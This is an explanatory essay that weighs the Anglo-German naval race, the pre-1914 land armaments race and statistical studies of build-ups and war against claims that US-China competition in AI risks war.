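# Do historical arms races like the Anglo-German naval race show that AI competition risks war?

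## The Anglo-German naval race and its part in the war of 1914

The Anglo-German naval race was a contest in battleship building between the German and British empires before the First World War. It began with the German Navy Laws of 1898 and 1900, became an open competition between 1906 and 1909, and had already slackened on the German side when the two countries went to war on 4 August 1914. Kate Epstein, a historian at Rutgers University-Camden, observes that analysts of US–China relations use the Anglo-German rivalry as a historical parallel more often than any other. In debates about artificial intelligence, the argument is that two rivals armed against each other and a war followed, so the current AI competition between the United States and China may also end in war. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, list triggering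 a war among the dangers "familiar from past arms races", although they doubt that China is racing yet. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, treat faster arms racing as one possible route to a war between great powers.

In an arms race, two rival states increase their military power unusually fast, each in response to the other. Two states that arm quickly at the same time for unrelated reasons are not in an arms race. The clearest example of such a response in the naval race came in 1908 and 1909, when Germany started building four large warships a year and Britain responded with a programme of eight.

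Many arms races stem from a security dilemma, in which what one state does to make itself safer can make another less safe. Britain depended on the sea for its imports and its empire, so a German fleet strong enough to defend Germany in the North Sea was also strong enough to alarm London. Germans also feared the British fleet. The naval historian Matthew Seligmann describes a "Copenhagen complex", a dread that the Royal Navy would appear without warning and sink the young German fleet in harbour, as it had destroyed the Danish fleet in the Napoleonic Wars. Meanwhile, British readers were buying novels about a surprise German invasion.

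In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis described two opposed models of how such a situation can end in war. In the spiral model, arming frightens a rival that wanted only security, so both sides arm further and war becomes more likely. In the deterrence model, war comes when an aggressive rival meets weakness, so arming keeps the peace. An MIT OpenCourseWare course handout, *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, restates the two as opposite mistakes. In a spiral, a government makes threats expecting them to improve the other side's behaviour, but they worsen it. In the deterrence model, concessions backfire because the other side concludes that its threats have worked, asks for more and ignores later warnings.

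Both the spiral model and the deterrence model can explain the naval race. In the spiral model, each German navy law led Britain to build more ships and move closer to France, which Germans then took as proof of British hostility. In the deterrence model, Germany's leaders wanted to overturn British power at sea and would have taken any British restraint as a sign that pressure worked, so Britain's only sensible course was to outbuild them. Which model fits better depends largely on whether Germany wanted security or expansion. The handout adds a third possibility, that a state can be an aggressor without knowing it, and gives the example of "neurotic Wilhelmine states", a reference to Kaiser Wilhelm II's Germany. Concessions may be safer than threats when dealing with such a state.

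### Tirpitz's fleet and the British reply

Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, head of the Imperial Naval Office, designed the naval laws of 1898 and 1900 with Britain in mind. According to Dirk Bönker's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015, in the academic war encyclopedia 1914-1918-online), the plan was to build two capital ships (the largest armoured warships) for every three British ones, to give Germany a real chance in a defensive battle in the North Sea.

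Historians call the reasoning behind this the "risk" theory. In this theory, Germany needed only a fleet strong enough that the Royal Navy would suffer heavy losses in beating it, which would leave Britain exposed to other naval powers such as France and Russia. A British government that understood the risk would avoid war with Germany and give way to it in imperial disputes. According to Seligmann, Britain would need at least 90 battleships to be certain of beating 60 German ones, and Tirpitz thought that it could neither pay for 90 nor find the crews. The theory depended on Britain staying on bad terms with France and Russia and running out of money before Germany did.

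At first British leaders worried more about France and Russia than about Germany. In a 1914-1918-online article on the wider armaments race, Eric Dorn Brose counts 39 British, 24 German, 22 Russian and 17 French battleships finished, launched or begun by 1904. Britain kept its best battleships at Gibraltar and Malta in case of war with France, and in 1902 it had allied with Japan largely to balance the Russian squadron in the Far East. Both threats shrank between 1904 and 1907. Britain settled its North African disputes with France in April 1904, and Japan destroyed most of the Russian fleet in 1904 and 1905. Germany tried to break the new Anglo-French friendship by challenging France over Morocco in 1905, but this led Britain and France to hold joint army staff talks. In 1907 Britain also settled its disputes with Russia in central Asia.

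The Royal Navy's launch of HMS Dreadnought in February 1906 changed which ships counted in the naval race. Dreadnought displaced nearly 18,000 tons, made 21 knots on steam turbines and carried ten 12-inch guns, while existing first-class battleships displaced about 12,000 tons, made 18 knots and carried four. It made every older battleship second-rate, including Britain's own large stock. Britain soon added the battle cruiser, which had similar guns, less armour and a speed of over 25 knots. Germany had to build the new types or drop out of the race. Its Navy Law of 1906 provided for three of these large ships a year, and the law of 1908 raised the rate to four for the next four years.

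The German programme set off the British "Navy Scare" of 1909. Many in Britain suspected that Germany was secretly building faster than its laws allowed. One Conservative member of parliament coined the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait", and Winston Churchill later joked that the Admiralty had asked for six ships, the economists had offered four, and the government had compromised on eight. The Liberal government forced through new taxes to pay for the ships, which caused a constitutional crisis. Germany had no comparable source of money because its central government could tax only consumption until 1913. According to Brose, it borrowed the funds for half of its new dreadnoughts.

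Negotiators tried several times to stop the race. In 1909 Germany offered to slow its building if Britain first promised to stay neutral in any continental war. Britain wanted the slowdown first and would not promise neutrality, since that would leave Germany free to defeat France and Russia. The British war minister, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin in February 1912 and met the same obstacle, while Germany was already preparing another navy bill. The prime minister, Herbert Asquith, concluded that only neutrality would satisfy Germany, "a promise we cannot give". Bönker thinks the talks never had a chance, partly because Tirpitz could veto any deal that the German civilians might have accepted. But the main disagreement was over what Britain would do if Germany attacked France, which an agreement on battleship numbers would not have settled.

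By 1914 Germany had 26 dreadnought battleships and battle cruisers built or on the way. Bönker counts 45 British ships in service or under construction, while Brose counts 37, of which 34 were complete by 1914 or 1915. Germany had about 70 per cent of the British total on Brose's count, slightly more than the two-thirds Tirpitz wanted, and 58 per cent on Bönker's. Tirpitz may therefore have come close to his ratio, but it did not have the effect he expected, because Britain had found the money to keep building and had made friends of the other naval powers. France and Russia were now building dreadnoughts too, and by 1916 or 1917 the three countries were on course to have 57, against 44 for Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy.

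### The race on land

Germany had already shifted its military spending from the navy towards the army. Shipbuilding budgets fell by 15 per cent after 1911, while army spending rose from £46.9 million in 1911 to £78.3 million in 1913, more than three times what the navy received. Germany was responding to tensions on the continent after a second crisis over Morocco in 1911 and the Balkan Wars of 1912 and 1913, which nearly drew in Austria-Hungary and Russia. Between 1911 and 1914 the peacetime German army grew from about 613,000 men to 811,000.

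In response, France lengthened military service from two years to three in 1913, which brought its army to 850,000. Also in response, Russia adopted a "Great Program" in June 1914 to enlarge its peacetime army by 45 per cent, to 1,885,000 men, by 1917, and to give it 8,358 quick-firing field guns, compared with Germany's 6,004 in 1914. This alarmed German leaders because their war plan required the army to defeat France before turning east against Russia, and a larger, better-equipped Russian army would be harder to hold off in the meantime.

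The chief of the German general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, asked for still more troops and learned in May 1914 that parliament would not pay for them. In early June he wished that matters would "finally boil over" and added, "We are ready—the sooner, the better for us." The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, said after the war that it had been "in a way" a preventive war, because the generals had told him that Germany could still fight without defeat in 1914 but not two years later. According to Brose, Germany and its allies raised their army spending faster than their opponents in 1912 and 1913, the opponents responded, and the response frightened the German generals. That sequence fits the spiral model rather better than the naval race does, whatever Germany's aims were.

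### What historians make of the two races

Bönker holds that Britain had won the naval race almost as soon as it began, that diplomats learned to work around it, and that it "did not cause the decision for war in 1914". The British lead and the fall in German shipbuilding support this view. But Bönker also argues that the race soured relations and left less room for diplomacy, and that Germany's defeat in it fed a panic among the German elite about losing the rank of a world power. Bönker considers this panic a necessary condition of German brinkmanship in July 1914. This last link looks weaker than the rest, because the German elite had other grounds for panic and the recorded remarks of Moltke and Bethmann Hollweg that summer concern Russian and French soldiers.

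A larger group of naval historians, among them Arthur Marder, Paul Kennedy and Volker Berghahn, gives the race an indirect part in the war. They usually argue that the German fleet turned Britain against Germany and towards France and Russia. A simple version of this claim doesn't fit the dates, because Britain's agreements with France in 1904 and Russia in 1907 came before the German naval law of 1908. Those agreements served mainly to protect British interests in North Africa and India, and Russia's defeat by Japan and German bullying over Morocco did much to bring Britain closer to France and Russia. The better evidence for the claim comes from after 1911, when Britain brought its newest pre-dreadnought battleships home from the Mediterranean to face Germany. France took over the main responsibility there and left the Channel to the Royal Navy. Each navy now relied on the other to cover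 a coast or a sea route, and the German fleet had made this arrangement necessary.

Brose goes further and argues that the naval race directly helped turn a European war into a world war by bringing in Britain and helping to bring in the Ottoman Empire. On the causes within Europe, Brose largely follows David Stevenson's *Armaments and the Coming of War* and David Herrmann's *The Arming of Europe and the Making of the First World War* (both 1996), which emphasize land armaments. Herrmann describes the army increases of the early 1900s as a "steady peacetime development"; the sharp growth came only in the last years before 1914. Annika Mombauer's research on Moltke adds documents in which German officers and officials press for war while the odds still favour them.

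Historians also dispute whether Britain was racing against Germany at all. Jon Sumida and Nicholas Lambert, who used a much wider range of archives than earlier historians, find that the Admiralty kept planning to defend a global empire and regarded France and Russia as equal or greater threats for longer than in the standard account. If that is right, part of the British build-up was not a response to Germany, and the contest fits the definition of an arms race less well. Epstein sides with them and traces the standard account to Marder, who in 1938 had four weeks in the Admiralty's record office and could not freely choose which papers to see. Epstein complains that analysts of US–China relations still base their comparison on Marder's version, which they usually take from Kennedy.

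Seligmann rejects the case that such "revisionists" make. He notes that Russia had hardly any navy left after 1905, and that British naval intelligence was reporting on the German danger from the start of the century. The North Sea coast, unlike the Channel coast, also had few defended harbours. Some revisionists argue that Admiral John Fisher, the head of the Royal Navy, meant to replace battleships with torpedo craft and battle cruisers. Seligmann replies that Britain had ordered 32 dreadnought battleships by August 1914 and stationed all of them facing Germany.

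The two sides are partly talking about different years. The 32 battleships are strong evidence about British policy after 1908 but little evidence about 1904, when Fisher began to design the Dreadnought with every possible enemy in view. Bönker divides the period similarly, with other threats driving British building until well after 1906 and Germany becoming a primary concern by 1908, alongside the defence of the empire. The Dreadnought, the most famous ship of the race, was therefore not mainly a reply to Germany, though the 1909 programme was.

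### July 1914, step by step

On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. The war that followed spread in stages, and the role of armies and fleets differed from stage to stage.

| Stage | Part of the armies | Part of the fleets |
|---|---|---|
| Austria-Hungary goes to war with Serbia, late July | Vienna wanted a land war and had German backing | None |
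| Russia mobilises to help Serbia | Mobilisation set the German war plan in motion | None |
| Germany declares war on Russia and France, early August | The plan required a quick victory over France, and the generals feared Russia's strength by 1917 | Indirect at most |
| Britain declares war on Germany, 4 August | German forces were invading Belgium and France | Disputed |
| The Ottoman Empire enters, late October | Fear of Russia had led it to seek a German alliance | Substantial |

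The first three stages produced a general European war, and none of them depended on the German fleet. But without the fleet, Germany might have had a larger army sooner, or a friendlier Britain, and its leaders might then have taken different risks.

The naval race's role in Britain's decision to enter the war is the hardest to judge. Brose notes that the foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, and his assistant Eyre Crowe reasoned that if Britain stayed out, Germany would sweep French ships from the sea and then grow too powerful for the Royal Navy to contain. On the night of 3 August the Admiralty was also sending ships out against possible German raiders on the trade routes. But the British government did not behave in July as if the naval rivalry had made it eager to fight. According to Mombauer's *Guilt or Responsibility?*, a review of the debate over the war's origins, most historians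 have seen London as the only capital where leaders were reluctant to contemplate war. The threat of civil war in Ireland occupied ministers until the last days of July. Britain's refusal to promise neutrality in 1909 and 1912 had also rested on what Germany might do to France and Russia, a worry that would have existed without Tirpitz's fleet. The fleet probably strengthened a case for war that already existed because of the German army.

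Warships mattered more in the Ottoman Empire's entry into the war. In early August the Admiralty seized two new dreadnoughts in British yards just before Ottoman crews could sail them home. Of the three men who dominated the government in Constantinople, only Enver Pasha had wanted to join the war. The seizure enraged the public and Cemal Pasha, who demanded the ships back. Germany offered compensation and transferred two cruisers, Goeben and Breslau, to the Ottoman navy. At the end of October Enver sent them to bombard the Crimea. The empire had negotiated an alliance with Germany before the seizure, mainly for protection against Russia, so the loss of the dreadnoughts cannot fully explain its entry, but it helped turn a defensive treaty into a war with Britain.

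Writers on present-day competition tend to cite the naval race and leave out the armies. Bellin (2023), in *Lessons from the Anglo-German Arms Race for the United States Navy*, compares navies with navies, which is a closer match than navies with AI. Prasad and Welch, in *AI Race*, use the dreadnoughts as their model of an "indefinite" race, which has no finish line and requires a state to stay ahead at all times. They conclude that an American lead in AI would deter China from attacking Taiwan. They write that Germany had four dreadnoughts in 1908 and Britain two, but Britain had four ships of the new types in service by then, and Germany had only just launched its first. Four was the number of ships that the German law of 1908 provided for each year.

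Their essay also contains a better parallel in its warning about "temporal claustrophobia", the now-or-never pressure on leaders who expect their position to worsen. They give Japan in 1941 as an example but do not apply the idea to 1914, although Moltke felt the same pressure that June because the Russian army was growing. On whether a lead deters war, Phillip Karber remarks in the foreword to Skold (2023), *The Race with No Finish Line*, a study of the dreadnought race, that Britain won the battleship competition and war with Germany still broke out. A British lead at sea had little chance of preventing the war, since the fighting started over Serbia and the German plan sent armies across land frontiers.

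## Statistical tests of whether arms races lead to war, 1979 to 2025

The naval race is one case, so even complete agreement about it would not show how often arms races end in war. Political scientists have therefore collected many confrontations between states and counted how many became wars. These are usually militarized disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. Most never become wars, so researchers can test whether war is more common when both sides had been arming quickly beforehand.

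Budget figures show that two states armed at the same time, but not that each was responding to the other. Most of these studies therefore measure mutual military build-ups, although many use the term "arms race". Nioutsikos, Travlos and Daskalopoulou, who study Greece and Turkey, point out that a state with several opponents may be arming against a third country, and that a change in military technology can raise many countries' budgets at once. If Sumida and Lambert are right about the Admiralty, British shipbuilding in the early 1900s was partly directed at countries other than Germany. Private investment in AI would not appear in military budgets.

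### Wallace's test and the objections to it

Michael Wallace, a political scientist at the University of British Columbia, ran the first large test. In *Arms Races and Escalation*, Wallace (1979) gave each of 99 serious disputes between major powers a score for the arming that came before it. Wallace fitted a smooth curve to each country's military spending to remove year-to-year jumps, used the curve to calculate how fast spending was rising before the dispute, and multiplied the two countries' rates to get the score. A high score was supposed to mean that both countries had been arming fast, because the product is small when either rate is close to zero.

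War followed 23 of the 28 disputes with a high score (82 per cent) and only 3 of the other 71 (4 per cent). Wallace concluded that arms races were at least an early warning of war and might play a central part in causing it. He also drew lessons for SALT II, the American–Soviet treaty on nuclear arms then under debate.

Morrow (1989) explains in *A Twist of Truth* that Wallace looked for build-ups only in the years before serious disputes, so the data left out any arms race that never produced one. With this design, Wallace could test what Morrow calls the "tinderbox hypothesis", which holds that arms races do not necessarily cause wars but make it easier for a small incident to start one.

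The sharpest critic, Paul Diehl, tried to repeat the study in an article also called *Arms Races and Escalation* (Diehl 1983) but could not. Wallace had described the index but had not published the scores, and the description was not enough to reproduce them. Other researchers therefore could not check why a particular dispute counted as one of the 28.

The index could also count a one-sided build-up as an arms race. If one state raises its spending by 30 per cent a year and its opponent by 4 per cent, the product is 120, almost the same as for two states that each raise theirs by 11 per cent. But in the first pair, one state arms hard while the other barely reacts, which is dangerous according to the deterrence model. Counting such pairs as arms races can make wars that the deterrence model explains better look like evidence for the spiral model.

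The most damaging objection was to how Wallace counted the world wars. Wallace split each dispute into pairs of states and treated each pair as a separate case. The war of 1914 became several cases, including Germany against Russia, Germany against France and Germany against Britain, and each added to the total of arms races that ended in war. But these outcomes were not independent. The Anglo-German naval race, for example, would count as ending in a separate war, although Britain's decision to fight depended heavily on events on land. Wallace even included the Soviet Union and Japan in 1945, when the Second World War was nearly over. Most of the support for Wallace's result came from the two world wars, so the 23 wars provide far fewer than 23 independent tests of the idea.

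### Smaller effects in later tests

Diehl ran a new test on disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1970, with a simpler rule. Diehl counted a build-up as mutual only if both sides' military spending had grown by an average of at least 8 per cent a year over the three years before the dispute, so a one-sided build-up could not qualify. Diehl also stopped splitting disputes into pairs. War now followed 3 of 12 disputes with a mutual build-up and 10 of 74 without one. Some versions of the table swap the rows and columns, giving 3 of 13 and 9 of 73. Diehl concluded that arms races had no apparent relationship with escalation.

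Mike Horn (1984) used the same disputes with different thresholds and got results between Wallace's and Diehl's. According to Morrow, at most 9 of Horn's 15 six-year races ended in war, and 6 of 13 twelve-year races. Diehl and Horn had both corrected the same errors, so the large gap between their results suggests that, with only a dozen or so races, the findings depended heavily on how a race was defined.

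In *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997), Susan Sample tried to settle the matter by combining the rival measures of military build-ups with the rival lists of disputes. With every combination, disputes after a build-up were more likely to become wars. One test applied Diehl's measure to a larger set of 257 disputes between major powers. War followed 14 of the 53 disputes with a build-up and 17 of the 204 without one.

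A dataset released in 2025 covers 2,324 confrontations between rival states, including minor powers, going back to the 1830s. It counts a confrontation as a war if at least 1,000 people died in the fighting between the two states. Of the 95 confrontations with a mutual build-up, 20 were wars, compared with 180 of the other 2,229. The dataset's measure of build-ups is still provisional.

| Data | War after a build-up | War without one | Odds ratio | Share of wars with no build-up before them |
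|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace, 1979 | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) | 104 | 12% |
| Diehl, 1983 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 10 of 74 (14%) | 2.1 | 77% |
| Sample, 1997 | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) | 3.9 | 55% |
| Rival states, 2025 | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) | 3.0 | 90% |

The odds of war are the number of disputes that became wars divided by the number that did not. In Sample's data, the odds were 14 to 39, or 0.36, after a build-up and 17 to 187, or 0.09, without one. The odds ratio is the first figure divided by the second, or 3.9. A ratio of 1 would mean war was equally common in both groups. When war is common in one group, the odds ratio is much larger than the ratio of the percentages. For example, Wallace's 82 per cent is about 19 times his 4 per cent, but the odds ratio is 104.

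Diehl's difference could easily be due to chance. There were 13 wars among the 86 disputes, so if build-ups had no effect, the 12 disputes with build-ups would include about 1.8 wars on average. Diehl found three, and chance alone would produce three or more about one time in four. If one of those three disputes had ended peacefully, the odds ratio would have fallen from 2.1 to 1.3. But Diehl also had too few cases to rule out a real effect. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.5 to 9, which includes Sample's 3.9. In Sample's larger set, chance would produce a difference as large as the one observed only about three times in 10,000. Diehl and Sample disagree less than their conclusions suggest, and most of the difference comes from the number of disputes each studied.

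Sample also addressed two objections to the link. Removing the disputed pairs from the world wars made little difference to the result. Many build-ups that both Wallace and Diehl had classed as harmless involved countries that were at war with each other within five years. The Morocco crisis of 1911 shows how this can happen. France and Germany settled it without fighting, so a study of single disputes would class it as peaceful, but they were at war three years later. Counting only the immediate outcome may therefore understate the danger.

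In these later figures, a build-up raises the odds of war roughly three- or fourfold, but about three-quarters of disputes that follow a build-up still end without war. In the 2025 data, nine in ten wars began without a mutual build-up, partly because build-ups are rare in those data. The 2025 table also treats each confrontation as independent evidence, although the same pairs of states appear repeatedly, so the difference in war rates is probably less certain than a simple test of the table implies.

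### Major powers after 1945

The link between arms races and war is much weaker after the Second World War, the period that most resembles the present. *The Outcomes of Military Buildups* (Sample 2002) extended the work to disputes of all kinds. Mutual build-ups raised the chance of war between two major powers and between two minor states, but not between a major power and a minor one. Disputes over territory were much more likely to escalate than others in almost all circumstances. However, Sample found no pattern of escalation among major powers after 1945, and the patterns for the other two groups had changed substantially.

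Nuclear weapons are an obvious explanation, since they make a war between major powers far more destructive for both. The statistics cannot establish this, because other things also changed after 1945, including the alliances built by the United States and the Soviet Union. Major powers have also fought each other so rarely since then that a statistical test has very few wars to explain, so the finding does not show that build-ups between nuclear powers are safe. The odds ratios for major powers come largely from Tirpitz's time and the decades that followed, and nobody can apply them directly to the United States and China.

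### Do build-ups cause the wars?

The spiral model predicts a higher rate of war after build-ups, but other explanations could fit the same figures. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, replied to Sample that researchers still had to establish whether the link was direct, indirect or spurious. The main common cause they proposed was rivalry. Two states in an enduring rivalry, confronting each other repeatedly over many years, have reasons both to arm and to fight. Their wars would then tend to follow build-ups even if the weapons had no effect. Crescenzi and Diehl asked for tests that include several possible causes at once, since all the tables above compare only build-ups and wars. Sample (1998), in *Furthering the Investigation into the Effects of Arms Buildups*, accepted most of this as well reasoned.

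If build-ups cause wars, two governments can reduce the danger by agreeing to arm less. But if rivalry causes both the build-ups and the wars, limiting weapons may leave the danger much the same, as a deal on battleship numbers probably would have in 1912.

Later studies, including *Just Part of the Game?* (2011) by Toby Rider, Michael Findley and Diehl, looked at arms races within rivalries. According to Nioutsikos and colleagues, this research found a strong association between these arms races and the outbreak of disputes and wars. Researchers later came to see arms races as a secondary but still important cause of war between rivals.

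Comparing rivals with each other gives better evidence than comparing all states, because rivalry itself cannot explain a difference between two groups of rivals. The 2025 data have this advantage because they include only confrontations between rivals. But some rivalries are more hostile than others, and the same rivalry can grow more hostile over time. Nioutsikos and colleagues object that some definitions produce extremely long rivalries, such as a single one between Greece and the Ottoman Empire (later Turkey) from 1827 to 1930. Relations improve and worsen over a century, so a study that only records whether two states were rivals could easily miss a turn for the worse that led to both new weapons and war.

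Some evidence suggests that build-ups mattered in their own right, at least before the nuclear age. Nioutsikos and colleagues report that Sample later found a link between build-ups and escalation before 1946 that was independent of rivalry. John Vasquez and Paul Senese also found a strong independent effect before the nuclear age. They treat arming as one of several "steps to war", along with others such as territorial disputes.

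Reverse causation is harder to deal with. Governments that expect a war usually arm for it, so a build-up may come before a war because the war was already likely. The growth of the German army before 1914 looks the same in a dataset whether it helped to cause the war or only showed that German leaders expected one. Historians can look at the documents, which suggest that German leaders expected a war and that the build-up also helped to cause it.

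Statistics can also miss arms races that pushed leaders towards war. Greece and the Ottoman Empire (later Turkey) have fought four wars, yet some studies find no mutual build-up in their entire history. After the Greek navy beat the Ottoman navy in the First Balkan War, the Ottoman government set out to acquire two dreadnoughts. Greece ordered its own, but they would arrive later, so the prime minister, Eleftherios Venizelos, and the chief of staff, Ioannis Metaxas, began to consider attacking before the Ottoman ships were ready. Then the First World War broke out and Britain seized the two Ottoman ships. Nioutsikos and colleagues think only luck prevented a Greek attack. Spending figures could not have revealed that the naval race had given Greek leaders a motive for war, and there was no resulting war for statisticians to count.

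### Military spending and conflict since 1948

Some economists have tried to get round these problems by comparing countries with their own past. Benmelech and Monteiro (2025), in *Military Spending and War*, used data on 161 countries over 75 years and asked whether higher military spending went with armed conflict in the same year or in any of the next 20. Their equation is

Conflict(i, t+h) = country effect(i) + year effect(t) + γ(h) × log spending(i, t) + β × conflict(i, t−1) + error,

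where *i* is the country, *t* the year and *h* the number of years ahead. The country effect allows for lasting features such as a hostile neighbour. The year effect removes worldwide swings, and the term for conflict in the previous year allows for the fact that wars tend to continue. What remains is γ, which shows how the chance of conflict changes when a country spends more than usual.

Without adjustments, a 12 per cent increase in spending, the average size of a yearly change, was associated with a 0.5 percentage point rise in the chance of conflict. This rise was small, since countries were in conflict in 26 per cent of all the years studied. It became statistically indistinguishable from zero once Benmelech and Monteiro added the country and year effects. Over the longer run, the same increase in spending was associated with a fall of about 0.6 percentage points, which was still present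 after 20 years.

Reverse causation strengthens Benmelech and Monteiro's short-run finding. If governments spend more when they expect a war, spending will look more dangerous than it is. They found no short-run rise in the risk of war despite this bias, and they conclude that spending is unlikely to cause one. That reasoning holds as long as no equally strong bias runs the other way. Prosperity might create one, since a growing economy can pay for a larger army and may also make conflict less likely. But when they added national income to the long-run equation, the estimates hardly changed.

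Benmelech and Monteiro's evidence is much thinner on wars between states. The long-run fall comes entirely from conflicts between governments and non-state groups such as rebels. Countries were involved in such conflicts in 24 per cent of the years studied and in conflicts with other states in only 3 per cent. Military spending had no discernible effect on conflicts between states. The main data also include any conflict with at least 25 battle deaths a year, far below the scale of a war between major powers, though the overall results were similar when they counted only conflicts with at least 1,000.

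They then looked at pairs of countries, which is closer to the question of arms races. They write in their abstract that higher spending "causes a decrease in bilateral interstate conflict", but this overstates their results. They found no statistically significant effect on direct conflict between the two countries at any point in the 20 years, and the data contain at most 40 such conflicts. They found a decrease only when they also counted indirect conflict, such as one country supporting the other's enemies. An 11 per cent rise in joint spending was then associated with a fall of about 5 per cent in the already low chance of conflict ten years later. This result covers only pairs that had come into conflict at least once since 1948, and it disappeared when they included all pairs.

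The pair analysis cannot isolate arms races in any case, because it adds the two countries' budgets together and so cannot distinguish both countries arming from only one doing so. This is a cruder version of the fault in Wallace's index. Who is arming may matter a lot. Among democracies, a 12 per cent increase in spending went with a long-run fall of 3.6 per cent, relative to the average, in the chance of conflict, while autocracies saw a slight rise. Benmelech and Monteiro read this as a sign that arming deters attack when the state that arms is not planning one itself, which is close to what the deterrence model predicts.

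Benmelech and Monteiro found a positive short-run link between spending and conflict when they ended their sample in any year up to 1997, and they allow that spending may have raised the risk during that period. Their data begin after the two world wars, so they cannot test the link that Sample found before 1945. They did not find an effect on wars between states after 1945, which agrees with Sample's finding of no pattern among major powers in those years, but both results rest on very few wars.

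## When arming is dangerous, and whether AI competition fits

Even if build-ups make war more likely on average, a government may be right to arm. Suppose a state has a 20 per cent chance of war if it arms and a 30 per cent chance if it does not, because a stronger neighbour would see an opportunity to attack. Arming is the safer choice, but if war comes anyway, researchers will count it as a war that followed a build-up. They therefore cannot tell from the statistics which build-ups were mistakes.

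In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?* (2004), the political scientist Charles Glaser judges a build-up by whether it was the state's best way to protect itself and its other vital interests. If it was, arming was rational, and Glaser attributes any war that follows to the state's dangerous surroundings, since restraint would have been worse. If it was not, he calls the arming "suboptimal" and faults the state's own policy, because arming left the state less secure than restraint would have and made war unnecessarily likely.

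The answer depends partly on the state's goals, since a state that hopes to expand has reasons to arm that a contented state lacks. It also depends on four features of the state's situation.

| Feature | Favours arming | Favours restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Power | The state can outbuild its rival | The rival can match it or outbuild it |
| Offence–defence balance: how easy it is, with the weapons of the day, to attack compared with defending | Attack is easy, so falling slightly behind is dangerous | Defence is easy, so even a weaker state can protect itself |
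| Whether offensive and defensive weapons can be told apart | No, so buying only defensive weapons will not reassure the rival | Yes, so the state can protect itself without threatening the rival |
| What the state knows of its rival's motives | The rival probably wants to expand | The rival probably wants only security |

Glaser explained the reasoning for general readers in GW Research (2011), a university magazine. Oceans and nuclear weapons both favour defence. A state that can retaliate with nuclear weapons can deter a much richer enemy, so it has less need to match everything that enemy builds. Motives are harder to judge. During the Cold War, American hawks thought the Soviet Union wanted to expand and called for more weapons, while doves thought it was frightened and called for restraint. A state can give its rival some evidence of peaceful motives by answering restraint with restraint,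 which a state bent on conquest is less likely to do.

In this theory, two states that want only security can still end up at war. The danger is greatest when attack is easy and preparing to defend looks the same as preparing to attack. The spiral model fits that situation well, whereas the deterrence model fits a rival that wants to expand.

### Glaser's verdicts and the problem of hindsight

In the 2011 article, Glaser argues that three major build-ups were mistakes because they made the state that began them less secure when better alternatives were available: the German fleet, Japan's naval competition with the United States from the 1930s, and the American decision to build multiple-warhead missiles from the 1970s. Glaser assesses each state's decision separately, so Germany can have been wrong to challenge Britain at sea while Britain was right to respond.

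The 2004 article's other cases include the German army of 1912–1914 and the US Navy between the wars, according to Thomas Pankratz, who reviewed it for the Austrian Ministry of Defence. Pankratz finds it surprising that nearly all the states Glaser examined armed against their own interests. Perhaps states usually arm badly, but the best option is also much easier to see in hindsight.

An arms build-up can be reasonable when it begins and still turn out to have been unnecessary, as the American atomic bomb project shows. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022), which applies Glaser's idea to AI, most of the scientists who pressed for the bomb feared that Germany would build one first. But Hitler decided against an all-out effort in June 1942, because the weapon would have taken three or four years and come too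 late for the war. The essay still calls the American scientists "surely right" to press ahead in 1942, given how little they knew. In the late 1950s, American experts believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, but a 1961 intelligence estimate put the Soviet total at four, against about 40 American missiles. That mistake is harder to excuse because the US Army and Navy had disagreed with the experts at the time.

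The later stages of the German naval programme are also hard to excuse. Tirpitz assumed that Britain would stay on bad terms with France and Russia, which was a fair guess in 1898. By the end of 1907 people could already see that he had been wrong, yet Germany sped up its shipbuilding the next year.

Pankratz also doubts that such cases can guide policy today, because they involve great powers of similar strength and the United States had no equal in 2004. China's growth has since weakened that objection.

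### Is the AI competition an arms race?

*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Paul Scharre, 2021) argues that military competition in AI is not an arms race. AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity or the internal combustion engine than to a missile, and its largest effect on national power may come through civilian productivity. Scharre also applies Wallace's definition of an arms race, in which military spending grows by more than 10 per cent a year, compared with a normal 4 or 5 per cent. One estimate put American military research and development in AI at $5 billion in the 2020 fiscal year, about 0.7 per cent of a defence budget of more than $700 billion. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put the share at roughly 1 per cent and described an "adoption competition", in which the military that is best at putting the technology to use gains the advantage.

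The argument about AI as a general technology is stronger than the one about budgets. If the Pentagon had doubled its AI spending from $5 billion to $10 billion in one year, the defence budget would have grown by only about 0.7 per cent. A very fast race in one military technology could therefore go unnoticed in the total. Private companies also pay for most AI development. Scharre replies that counting their money would weaken the case for calling it an *arms* race, since little of it goes into weapons. But armed forces can adopt a commercial system after a company has paid to develop it, so spending on weapons alone understates what they gain.

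James Lewis, of the Washington think tank CEPA, reaches the same conclusion as Scharre with a different argument. Lewis argues that dozens of private firms are competing for revenue and market share, and that nobody spoke of an "internet arms race" 25 years ago. This describes the chatbot market fairly but leaves out what armed forces are doing. The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, has ordered the military to build AI into a range of its systems and said that "speed wins". In the war in Ukraine, both sides use drones that can identify and destroy targets without explicit human permission. Kempkey and colleagues describe arms race dynamics in military AI as "already observable" and point to a network through which China, Russia, Iran and North Korea exchange knowledge.

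AI competition as a whole does not fit the definition of an arms race, because most of it is not an increase in military power. The military part may fit, but showing this would require evidence that the United States and China are each speeding up their military AI programmes because of the other. Historians still disagree about whether Britain built battleships because of Germany, even though battleships are much easier to count than military AI programmes.

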